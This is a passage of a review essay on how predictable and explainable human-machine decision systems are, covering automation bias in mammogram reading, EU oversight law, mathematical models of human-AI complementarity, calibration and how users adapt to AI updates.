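# Predicting and explaining the decisions of combined human-machine systems

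## What a combined human-machine decision system is, and what it means to predict or explain one

A combined human-machine decision system, or combined system, consists of one or more people and one or more machines that together produce a decision. For example, a judge may read a computed risk score before ruling on bail, or an analyst may hand part of an investigation to an AI agent. Designers and lawmakers often assume that including a person makes such a system easier to predict and explain.

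Breast screening provides a simple example for defining terms. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, has already marked one patch of tissue on the scan and proposed a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologist sees the scan and the mark together, then decides.

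A hospital can begin with component tests, which examine the person or the machine alone. It can give the radiologist unmarked scans and run the classifier on stored scans with known outcomes. Neither test shows what the radiologist does once the mark is on the screen. That depends on reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the machine's output.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist shows this bias by passing over a visible lump because the classifier did not mark it, or by recalling a healthy woman because of a mistaken mark. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a machine's output even when it is good. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review evidence of both in *Human-machine social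 systems*. They report that people tend to trust algorithmic advice more than advice from another person or a crowd, but may avoid it if they do not understand it or feel that it threatens their control.

A 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* tested for automation bias in this setting. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside BI-RADS suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

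Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radiologist alone judges 80 scans in 100 correctly, the classifier alone 88, and the two together 85. This is augmentation, because the combined system does better than the person alone. Synergy would require it to do better than both, which here means judging more than 88 scans correctly. Whether synergy is possible depends partly on overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Overlap is high if both work from the same image and lower if the classifier also uses old scans that the radiologist never opens. Synergy also depends on error correlation, how often the person and machine tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the classifier misses the same faint cancers as the radiologist, it can't help the radiologist find them.

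All of this can change with use. The hospital may retrain the classifier on reports that radiologists wrote after seeing its marks, or radiologists may start searching unmarked tissue less carefully. Either would be a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions change the people, machine or data behind its later decisions.

### The main arrangements

The radiologist's case is only one way to combine a person and a machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, note that classifications of automation usually depend on sequence (whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's own view) and initiative (whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless someone stops it). A practical way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

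| Arrangement | The machine's part | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice before a decision | Supplies a mark, score or forecast | Decides | There is no decision |
| Approval of a proposed decision | Proposes a complete decision | Accepts or rejects it | The proposal waits or takes effect, depending on the design |
| Handling of exceptions | Decides routine cases and passes on the rest | Decides the cases passed on | Routine decisions stand |
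| Delegation to an agent | Pursues a goal through many actions of its own | Sets the goal and may interrupt | The agent carries on |
| Network of many people and machines | Many machines respond to people and to each other | Many people do the same | Everyone else carries on |

Approval has the simplest formal description. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of such systems, write the overseer's behaviour as a function

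ρ: X × Y × Z → {accept, reject}

where X is the input (their running example is a message on an online forum), Y is the machine's label for it (hate speech or not), and Z is whatever expertise the moderator brings. An outsider with the system's logs has X and Y. Z is in the moderator's head, and it is the reason for having a moderator at all. So anyone who wants to foresee the decision lacks the very input that the person contributes.

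In the designs that Punzi and colleagues call "learn to abstain", a further machine step assigns each case either to the person or to the machine. The person can therefore apply common sense to exceptions only in the cases that this step passes on. If the machine makes an absurd error with high confidence, nobody sees it. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still keep control, because its designers gave it no way to hand over to a person.

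A person using an agent may see the finished result but little of how the agent produced it. In a network, there may be no single decision to inspect. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an online cryptocurrency marketplace where traders herd after a bot buys, which increases the volume of purchases. The increase results from many traders' individual choices, and nobody decided on it as a whole.

### Three things to predict

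A system may be predictable in one sense and not in another. A patient wants to know whether her radiologist will recall her. A hospital manager may care only about how many cancers the unit will miss next year. A regulator may ask how that number will change when the hospital installs a new classifier.

A system's error rate can be stable even when its individual decisions are hard to predict, just as an insurer can predict the number of claims without knowing who will make them. If the radiologist always follows the classifier's mark, however, anyone with a copy of the classifier can predict every decision. The combined system is then exactly as predictable as the classifier because the radiologist adds nothing to it, so that predictability is not a reason to include a radiologist.

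The effect of a change is usually harder to predict than the error rate, since past records come from the old pairing. The radiologist learned when to rely on the old classifier, and the new one makes different mistakes. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that users form a mental model of how an AI system behaves largely through experience. If the system's logic changes, they may not notice, or may be unable to update their mental model. Results from other hospitals are of limited help because of heterogeneity, which means real differences in effect between studies, beyond what chance in sampling would produce. Even an accurate average over many hospitals can therefore be a poor forecast for the next one.

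### Cause, justification and responsibility

Suppose the radiologist recalls the woman, and a colleague asks why. The radiologist replies, "The edge of the mass looked irregular." This is a justification, meaning the reasons a person gives for a decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. The reply may be sincere and medically sound, but the radiologist might have dismissed the same edge if the classifier had not marked it.

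A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision, and one can test it by asking what would have changed that decision. Here the test would be to show the same scan without the mark, either to this radiologist after a long interval or to a group of similar radiologists, and see whether they still recall the patient. A hospital rarely has occasion to do this for a single patient. The radiologist's reply is easy to obtain, but people can easily mistake it for the result of the test.

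Responsibility concerns who must answer for the decision. A hospital's rules can make radiologists answerable for every report they sign, however the mark affected their judgement. Such a rule reliably identifies who is answerable but not what caused the decision, so an inquiry that only names the responsible person has not explained the decision.

### The case for the person

The best argument for the assumption under test is that people are unpredictable within familiar limits. It does not require people to be more regular than machines, and they are not. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machine behaviour as tending to be predictable and persistent, whereas people make errors, adapt and give in to social pressure. But a radiologist shares a large stock of common sense with the patient, so the patient can roughly guess what the radiologist will find alarming. A radiologist who sees the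 classifier mark a pacemaker as a tumour will ignore the mark, which keeps the machine's strangest errors out of the final decision. Colleagues can question the radiologist afterwards. Radiologists also have a reason to be careful that classifiers lack, because they may lose their licence over a careless report.

If all this holds, adding a person narrows the range of things the system might do, even if each decision within that range is harder to predict. It also provides someone to question about a decision. But the person can notice an absurd output only if they see it, questioning them helps only if they know why they decided as they did, and accountability improves decisions only if they had the power to decide otherwise.

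### How European law relies on the assumption

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision with real human involvement therefore falls outside the article. When the law permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the required safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention.

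European regulators' 2018 guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and that review must be more than a token gesture. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sets out practical tests of whether the reviewer has the authority, training, independence and means, including time, to change the outcome. A reviewer given 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. The AEPD also cites the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, on credit scoring. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, bases its own decision decisively on that score. This applies even when a bank employee makes the final decision.

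The EU's AI Act treats the person as a control on the machine. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

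None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and migration. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The 2028 date applies to the radiologist's classifier, because medical devices stay within the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

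Awareness of a bias is also a weak requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. A radiologist who knows about automation bias may still rely too much on a system's output when there are forty scans to read before lunch.

### Where the doubt came from

Doubts about human oversight of machines are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may be a beginner again. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half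 an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge's deeper point is that if designers brought in the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions. Operators who disagree with a decision also cannot find the step they disagree with unless the computer uses methods and works at a speed they can follow. This checking problem arises in almost every kind of combined system, including those where the vigilance argument is weaker. The vigilance argument applies best to exception handling and delegation, and less well to a radiologist who reads every scan, because that work is not passive monitoring. Endsley extends the checking problem to AI advice, arguing that people anchor on the machine's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so their judgement is not an independent check.

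Also in 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued that researchers should study people and their technology as one unit, a joint cognitive system, instead of analysing the human and the machine separately. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, safety theorists had been unable to explain how operators could be so confused about the state of their own plant. Hollnagel and Woods's argument is about method, and it leaves open whether a joint cognitive system is predictable.

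Much later, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about machines in *Machine behaviour*, calling for a research programme that draws on other sciences as well as computer science. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, interpret the aim as studying AI systems by observing and measuring their actions.

Tsvetkova and colleagues make the boldest claim. They write in their abstract that collective outcomes in networks of interacting people and machines "cannot be deduced" from human or machine behaviour alone. In the body of the paper, they write "cannot be necessarily deduced". This weaker claim, that deduction may fail rather than must fail, is much easier to defend. The paper is a narrative review of selected examples, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

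The newest form of the doubt is whether the person does anything. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", which they compare to greenwashing, for describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to reassure people when the human has no evident effect. They argue that the phrase comes from robotics, where a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. In ordinary speech, being "kept in the loop" means only receiving information, so the phrase can suggest that a person helps control a system when they are merely informed about it. They also see a legal incentive, since human involvement can take a system outside rules written for full automation.

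Wilson and colleagues do not count how many systems fit the description, but they propose surveys of how often people override the machine. Some cases are clear. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group could not change how the algorithm was applied, as the EDPS notes. Cases where the person has authority are harder to judge. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. The officers made the decisions but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement does not establish automation bias, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right or that usually matched what they already thought. For the same reason, a low override rate could mean either that the machine is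 good or that the person is inattentive. The mammogram experiment is better evidence because it shows what the radiologists did when the machine was wrong.

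## Mathematical results on what the parts reveal about the whole

The invented radiologist judges 80 scans in 100 correctly and the classifier judges 88 correctly, but the component tests do not show whether the radiologist's 20 errors and the classifier's 12 fall on the same scans. If all 12 of the classifier's errors were among the radiologist's 20, even an observer who always picked the better of the two answers would score only 88. If the two never erred on the same scan, that observer would score 100, and one who always picked the worse answer would score 68. Given only the two test results, the combined accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 100%, even if the radiologist never abandons an answer that the classifier shares.

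*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this dependence by excess joint error, which is the share of cases that both get wrong minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. Here, independence would give a share of 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024, or 2.4 shared errors in 100 scans. If each part's accuracy is fixed, every additional shared error lowers the best score that any method of choosing between the two answers could reach. Shared errors often occur because some cases are hard for everyone, and engineers' reliability models also start from this idea.

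The same paper splits the person's accuracy according to whether the AI is right. For example, a radiologist working alone might be right on 72 of the 88 scans that the classifier gets right, and on 8 of the 12 that it gets wrong. With the marks on screen, those figures might become 76 and 4. The radiologist's accuracy is 80% in both cases, but with the marks the radiologist can correct only half as many of the classifier's errors.

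### A model of double-counted evidence

In 2022 Steyvers and colleagues published a Bayesian model that combines the answers and confidence of people and classifiers. They used it to work out when a person paired with a classifier beats two people or two classifiers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also models what the person does with the AI's advice.

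| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | τₕ for the person, τₐ for the AI | How much evidence each has, and how informative it is |
| Overlap | λ | The share of the AI's evidence that the person already has |
| Awareness | α | How much of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
| Trust | β | A multiplier on the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount |

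The task is a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The evidence consists of cues, such as the irregular edge of a mass. Each cue is a number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the true answer. Given the true answer, the cues are independent. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and some cues may be available to both.

Each party adds up its cues into a log-likelihood ratio, ℓₕ or ℓₐ, which is positive when the evidence favours yes and negative when it favours no. Each ratio has a mean at distance τ from zero on the correct side, and a variance of 2τ. Each party's accuracy alone is the probability that its ratio falls on the correct side, which is therefore Φ(√(τ/2)). Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

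The person then answers yes if wₕℓₕ + wₐℓₐ is above zero. An ideal combiner, with α = 1 and β = 1, uses these weights:

wₕ = (τₕ − τₐλ) / (τₕ − τₐλ²)

wₐ = τₕ(1 − λ) / (τₕ − τₐλ²)

For anyone else, αλ replaces λ in both formulas, and β multiplies wₐ. A person with no awareness of overlap (α = 0) and full trust gives both signals a weight of 1 and simply adds them. Economists call this correlation neglect. The accuracy of the pair is Φ(r), where

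r = (wₕτₕ + wₐτₐ) / √(2(wₕ²τₕ + wₐ²τₐ + 2wₕwₐτₐλ))

The last term under the root is the penalty for shared evidence. If a shared cue is misleading, it misleads both parties, and a person who adds their signals counts that cue twice.

### A worked example

Suppose the person has capability 2 and the AI has capability 1. For simple addition, the numerator is 2 + 1 = 3, and the denominator is √(2 × 3) with no overlap and √(2 × (3 + 1.8)) with 90% overlap. At 90% overlap, the ideal combiner weights the person's evidence by 1.1/1.19 = 0.924 and the AI's by 0.2/1.19 = 0.168.

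| Who decides | r | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | √(2/2) = 1 | 84.1% |
| AI alone | √(1/2) = 0.707 | 76.0% |
| Person who adds the signals, no overlap | 3/√6 = 1.225 | 89.0% |
| Person who adds the signals, 90% overlap | 3/√9.6 = 0.968 | 83.4% |
| Ideal combiner, 90% overlap | 2.017/2.008 = 1.004 | 84.2% |

The person and the AI are equally accurate in all three combined rows. At 90% overlap, the person who adds the signals does worse than with no AI. Accuracy falls 5.6 points from 89.0%. About 4.7 of those points are lost because the AI adds little new evidence, and even the ideal combiner loses them. Double counting accounts for the remaining 0.9.

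For people with no awareness of overlap, Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for the AI's capability:

lower threshold = τₕ × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = τₕ × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

The person alone is most accurate below the lower threshold, a region they call impairment. The person and the AI together are most accurate between the thresholds, which they call complementarity, their word for synergy. The AI alone is most accurate above the upper threshold, a region they call automation. With full trust and 90% overlap, the thresholds in the example are 1.6 and 2.15. Synergy then requires an AI that is right between about 81.4% and 85.0% of the time when it works alone, a narrow range around the person's own 84.1%.

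The band widens as overlap falls. When λ is at or below 1 − β/2 (one half at full trust), there is no impairment region and even a weak AI helps a little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same threshold of one half in a related model, where synergy is impossible above a certain overlap, however capable the AI is.

A larger AI would not necessarily solve this problem. In the Kong model, an AI that picks up more cues at random from the same pool keeps the same expected overlap, which is the fraction of the whole pool that the person already has. To lower the overlap, the AI also needs different evidence.

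### Why a better AI can hurt, and less trust can help

If the overlap stays at 90%, improving a very weak AI from capability 0.1 to 0.57 raises its own accuracy from about 59% to 70% but lowers the accuracy of a person who adds its signal to their own from 83.7% to 83.1%. The AI's signal is too faint to change many answers at 0.1 but strong enough to do so at 0.57, when nine-tenths of it still repeats what the person already knew. Further improvement helps because the tenth that is new to the person also grows, and the pair becomes more accurate than the person alone at capability 1.6.

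*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a mistaken diagnosis. The agreement is poor evidence if both reacted to the same shadow, but it would be good evidence if the AI had worked from something else, such as old scans.

A person who gives the AI less weight also double-counts less of the evidence they share. In the worked example, lowering the trust weight from 1 to 0.285 raises accuracy at 90% overlap from 83.4% to 84.2%. A weight of about 0.18 would match the ideal combiner exactly, even though the person doesn't know that the evidence overlaps. With no overlap, lowering the weight to 0.285 reduces accuracy from 89.0% to 86.9%. Advice to trust an AI more, or less, is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the overlap, which people can't see on the screen.

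### The fit to ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used the part in which each worker answered alone, stated their confidence, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b (both from 2024), and answered again. After they dropped responses in which the AI recommended no definite answer, 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers remained.

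Seeing the AI's response raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone reached 88.4%, which puts it in the automation region. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The estimated trust weight was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have under the model. Within this model, the finding of undertrust is robust, since a second estimation method gave 0.254 and different treatments of extreme values gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.37.

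The two methods disagree about awareness of overlap, with the first putting it at 0.315 and the second at 1, the highest value the model allows. They also disagree about the amount of overlap. The first gives 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, while the second gives 7% and 13%, so they differ on which model has more. Kong and colleagues prefer the second method, which directly measures how human and AI performance vary together across questions. By that method, overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and zero in moral reasoning. When so little evidence is shared, a worker who allows for the overlap answers almost exactly like one who doesn't, so it is hard to distinguish the two using the data.

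This leaves the model's most surprising prediction untested. At a trust weight of 0.285, impairment requires an overlap above 86%, far more than either method found. The two thresholds also assume no awareness at all, an assumption Kong and colleagues reject for these workers. Kong and colleagues assigned each AI to a region by comparing observed accuracies, not by using the accuracy formula. The formula fits these data only roughly, giving GPT-4o alone an accuracy of 84%, more than four points too low.

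They also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, whereas the workers followed it in 70%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. A likely reason is that the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot when it was bad.

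### The no-free-lunch theorem

An ideal combiner needs to know the overlap. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask what a combiner can guarantee without knowing it. They consider two or more agents, human or machine, that each give a probability that the answer is yes. Every agent is calibrated, so that, for example, the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70%. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no.

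Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent are all unreliable by this definition.

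For any rule that sometimes goes against each agent, the proof constructs a set of cases on which the rule does worse than every agent. The example below applies this construction to the rule "follow whoever is more confident", with illustrative numbers.

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | Classifier's probability of cancer | Answer under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
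| 6 | Cancer | 60% | 10% | No cancer (wrong) |
| 4 | No cancer | 60% | 0% | No cancer (right) |
| 54 | No cancer | 0% | 10% | No cancer (right) |

Both agents are calibrated. The radiologist gives 10 scans a 60% chance of cancer, and 6 of them show it. The classifier gives 60 scans a 10% chance, and 6 of them show it. The radiologist is wrong on 4 scans, and the classifier and the rule are each wrong on 6. If we add 64 more scans with the agents' roles exchanged, each agent is wrong on 10 of the 128 scans, and the rule is wrong on 12. The rule fails because calibration describes an agent's probabilities on average, not on the scans where the other agent disagrees, which are the ones where the rule has to choose.

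The exception for certainty suggests a modest way to combine people and machines, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious errors, as when the radiologist ignores a mark on a pacemaker. But in the proof, an agent that is 95% certain can still be wrong every time it disagrees with the other, so the guarantee holds only for people who are never wrong when they feel certain.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often the usual rules fail on real scans. It covers yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of errors. If the score is squared error, averaging the probabilities is guaranteed to do no worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, or with restrictions on the kinds of cases that can occur. They note that the problem can be avoided if the agents' errors are independent or if there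 is data on how the agents behave together. Nobody can ensure that a person and an AI make independent errors, so in practice avoiding the problem means collecting joint data.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reply that people can use details of the case instead of applying a fixed rule. They understate the theorem by describing it as covering rules that use only overall accuracy, when the rules can use a separate probability for every case. Their reply still holds for a radiologist who notices something that neither probability reflects.

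They sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI initially agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Their definitions then imply that the pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than he or she introduces by overruling it when it was right. The invented radiologist and classifier score 85 together, while the classifier scores 88 alone, so the radiologist must have wrongly overruled three more answers than he or she corrected. Similarly, the pair beats the person alone only if the AI corrects more of the person's errors than it causes.

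This accounting needs no assumptions about how anyone reasons, but it can't predict how a new pair will behave, because the patterns have to come from watching that pair at work. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues find a "dominance trap", in which the AI's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. A person can therefore become less useful as a corrector as the AI improves, even if their skill stays the same.

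### Bounds from error correlation and confidence

In practice, people often do not know how good an AI is at a given task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who makes a numerical forecast and wants to be sure that using the AI's forecast will reduce squared error. The person knows how the two forecasts vary together but not how closely the AI's forecast tracks the truth. Steyvers and colleagues had assumed in their theoretical analysis that such quantities were known.

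Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. A forecast that gives the AI positive weight is guaranteed to help if and only if

γ < δ × (variance of the person's forecast around the truth) / (total variance of the person's forecast)

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the AI is better or the person is worse. Someone who knew the AI's quality exactly would not face this limit and could benefit from any evidence that was not fully redundant. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from uncertainty about the AI's quality, which testing can reduce.

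Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to forecast effect sizes, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure needs caution because the human forecasts there have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, which suggests something unusual in the data or their scaling. Prompts that told the model to reason differently from people usually left the correlation positive. However, a contrarian prompt turned it negative on the survey experiments, and the guaranteed combination then improved slightly on the best use of the human forecasts alone.

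Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model a pair in which each party gives an answer and a confidence level. They claim that a rule based on these answers and confidence levels can beat the better member only if the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold. In their model, the pair's performance also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

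The impossibility claim is doubtful. For two parties who are each 80% accurate, the paper's text gives a correlation threshold of 0.8, but its formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The paper does, however, present the formula as exact only near chance accuracy. More fundamentally, averaging two equally informative Gaussian signals multiplies r by √(2/(1 + c)), where c is the correlation between the signals' noise. This factor is above 1 whenever c is below 1, so a small gain is always available unless the noise is perfectly correlated.

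Their data are more useful than the boundary they claim. In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, the average gain was 4.2% for pairings below the threshold and 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, for those above it. Predicted and observed accuracy correlated at 0.94. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since pairs with more accurate members tend to be more accurate. But a model that used only accuracy fitted much worse, so error correlation and confidence carry information that the members' accuracies lack.

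### What happens to calibration

A pair might be accurate on average and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, ask whether the members' calibration carries over to the pair. They treat calibration as a matter of degree. A forecaster who gives every scan the average cancer rate is calibrated, but only across all scans together. A more expert forecaster is also calibrated within small groups of similar scans.

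One kind of program merges the AI's probabilities with the person's answer. Even the best possible version generally loses the person's calibration, though it keeps the AI's. The person may have judged a scan to be 60% likely to show cancer, but the program receives only a yes or a no. Another method uses a record of which answers the person tends to confuse, and assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's answer is independent of the AI's output. As the AI approaches the best possible predictor, that assumption fails and the merged probabilities become less calibrated. Experiments with human labels for images agreed with this result.

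Delegation sends each case to either the person or the AI instead of merging the two, and each keeps its own calibration. The hard part is then assigning the cases, which requires identifying where the person is better. That gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more fine-grained, and it becomes impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe, as the content moderator described by Punzi and colleagues does.

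Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that when people advised by an AI have extra information, the AI's confidence should be calibrated separately for each level of the person's own confidence. To do this, a developer needs both the AI's test results and a record of how confident people were on the same cases.

### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these results concern yes-or-no questions, but radiologists use a scale with several categories. ChatBench questions had four options, and Kong and colleagues reduced the answers to right or wrong. This hides whether a worker and an AI chose the same wrong answer or different ones, even though a disagreement would show the worker that at least one of the answers was wrong.

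The assumption that yes and no are equally likely matters less. Kong and colleagues prove that, for people with no awareness of overlap, if the person or the AI alone is at least as accurate as the pair at even odds, the same is true at any other odds. In breast screening, where most women have no cancer, the region of synergy can therefore be smaller than in the simple model but not larger.

A Gaussian distribution approximates evidence reasonably well when many small cues add up, but poorly when a single fact settles the matter. An example of the latter is the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" case, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. Campagner and colleagues build such cases into their framework. In ChatBench, 62% of the observations involved questions that the AI had got right on every attempt or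 wrong on every attempt, so its evidence was closer to binary than to Gaussian. Byun and Wilder show that negatively related errors guarantee an improvement in squared error even without the Gaussian assumption.

The models also treat awareness and trust as fixed habits. ChatBench provides some support for this. After sorting cases by whether the worker and the AI were right, Kong and colleagues found no detectable difference between how workers responded to GPT-4o and to Llama. But each worker used only one of the two, so the result shows that two groups behaved alike, not that one person's trust would stay the same after a month of use or a bad mistake by the AI.

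### What the models can predict

Combined systems can still be predictable in principle. Given measurements of overlap and reliance in a working pair, the Kong model predicts a specific accuracy for the pair and how a better AI or a different level of trust would change it. The model also predicts how often people will change their first answer, giving a second figure to check against the records.

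ChatBench offers a partial test of this approach. Kong and colleagues calculated how often workers ended up right in each of four situations, defined by whether the worker's first answer and the AI's answer were right. They held those rates fixed and changed only how often each situation arose with each AI. This reproduced about 93% of the difference between the gains from GPT-4o and Llama (confidence interval 68% to 148%). The rates came from the same data as the difference they were meant to explain, so forecasting a third AI's results before anyone used it would be a harder test. Even a successful forecast would predict only the share of correct answers, not which worker would change which answer.

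## Models and experiments on systems that change as they run

A forecast from the Kong model holds only while overlap, trust and each party's capability stay at their measured values. Feedback loops and software updates can change all of them, so a description that was accurate when the hospital installed its classifier can be wrong a year later.

### People adapt to the machine

Endsley's warning that users may not notice a change in a system's logic applies even when the change is an improvement. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor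 doesn't know this and may act on the new version's wrong predictions.

They tested the idea with an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The game set the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, only where Marvin made mistakes, such as on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead ask for a calculation that was always right but earned nothing. Marvin started at 80% accuracy, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average.

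Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before the update. They scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern and their scores levelled off.

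At these payment rates, a worker could lose most of their earnings in the worst case. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 answers in 100, all of them right, and earns 320 cents. Suppose that after the update all 15 of Marvin's errors fall among the objects on which this worker still accepts. The worker now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents, which is 94% less than before, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

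A developer can estimate this risk before releasing an update, using a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update adds no new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most routine updates probably involve a smaller increase in training data. When the researchers added a penalty for new errors to the training objective, compatibility rose, at first with little loss of accuracy.

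The danger may be smaller for experts than it was in the game. A radiologist can look at the scan and see that a mark is wrong, but Marvin's users had no way to judge an object for themselves.

Using a machine can also change what people do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 participants, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a full answer by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

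| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

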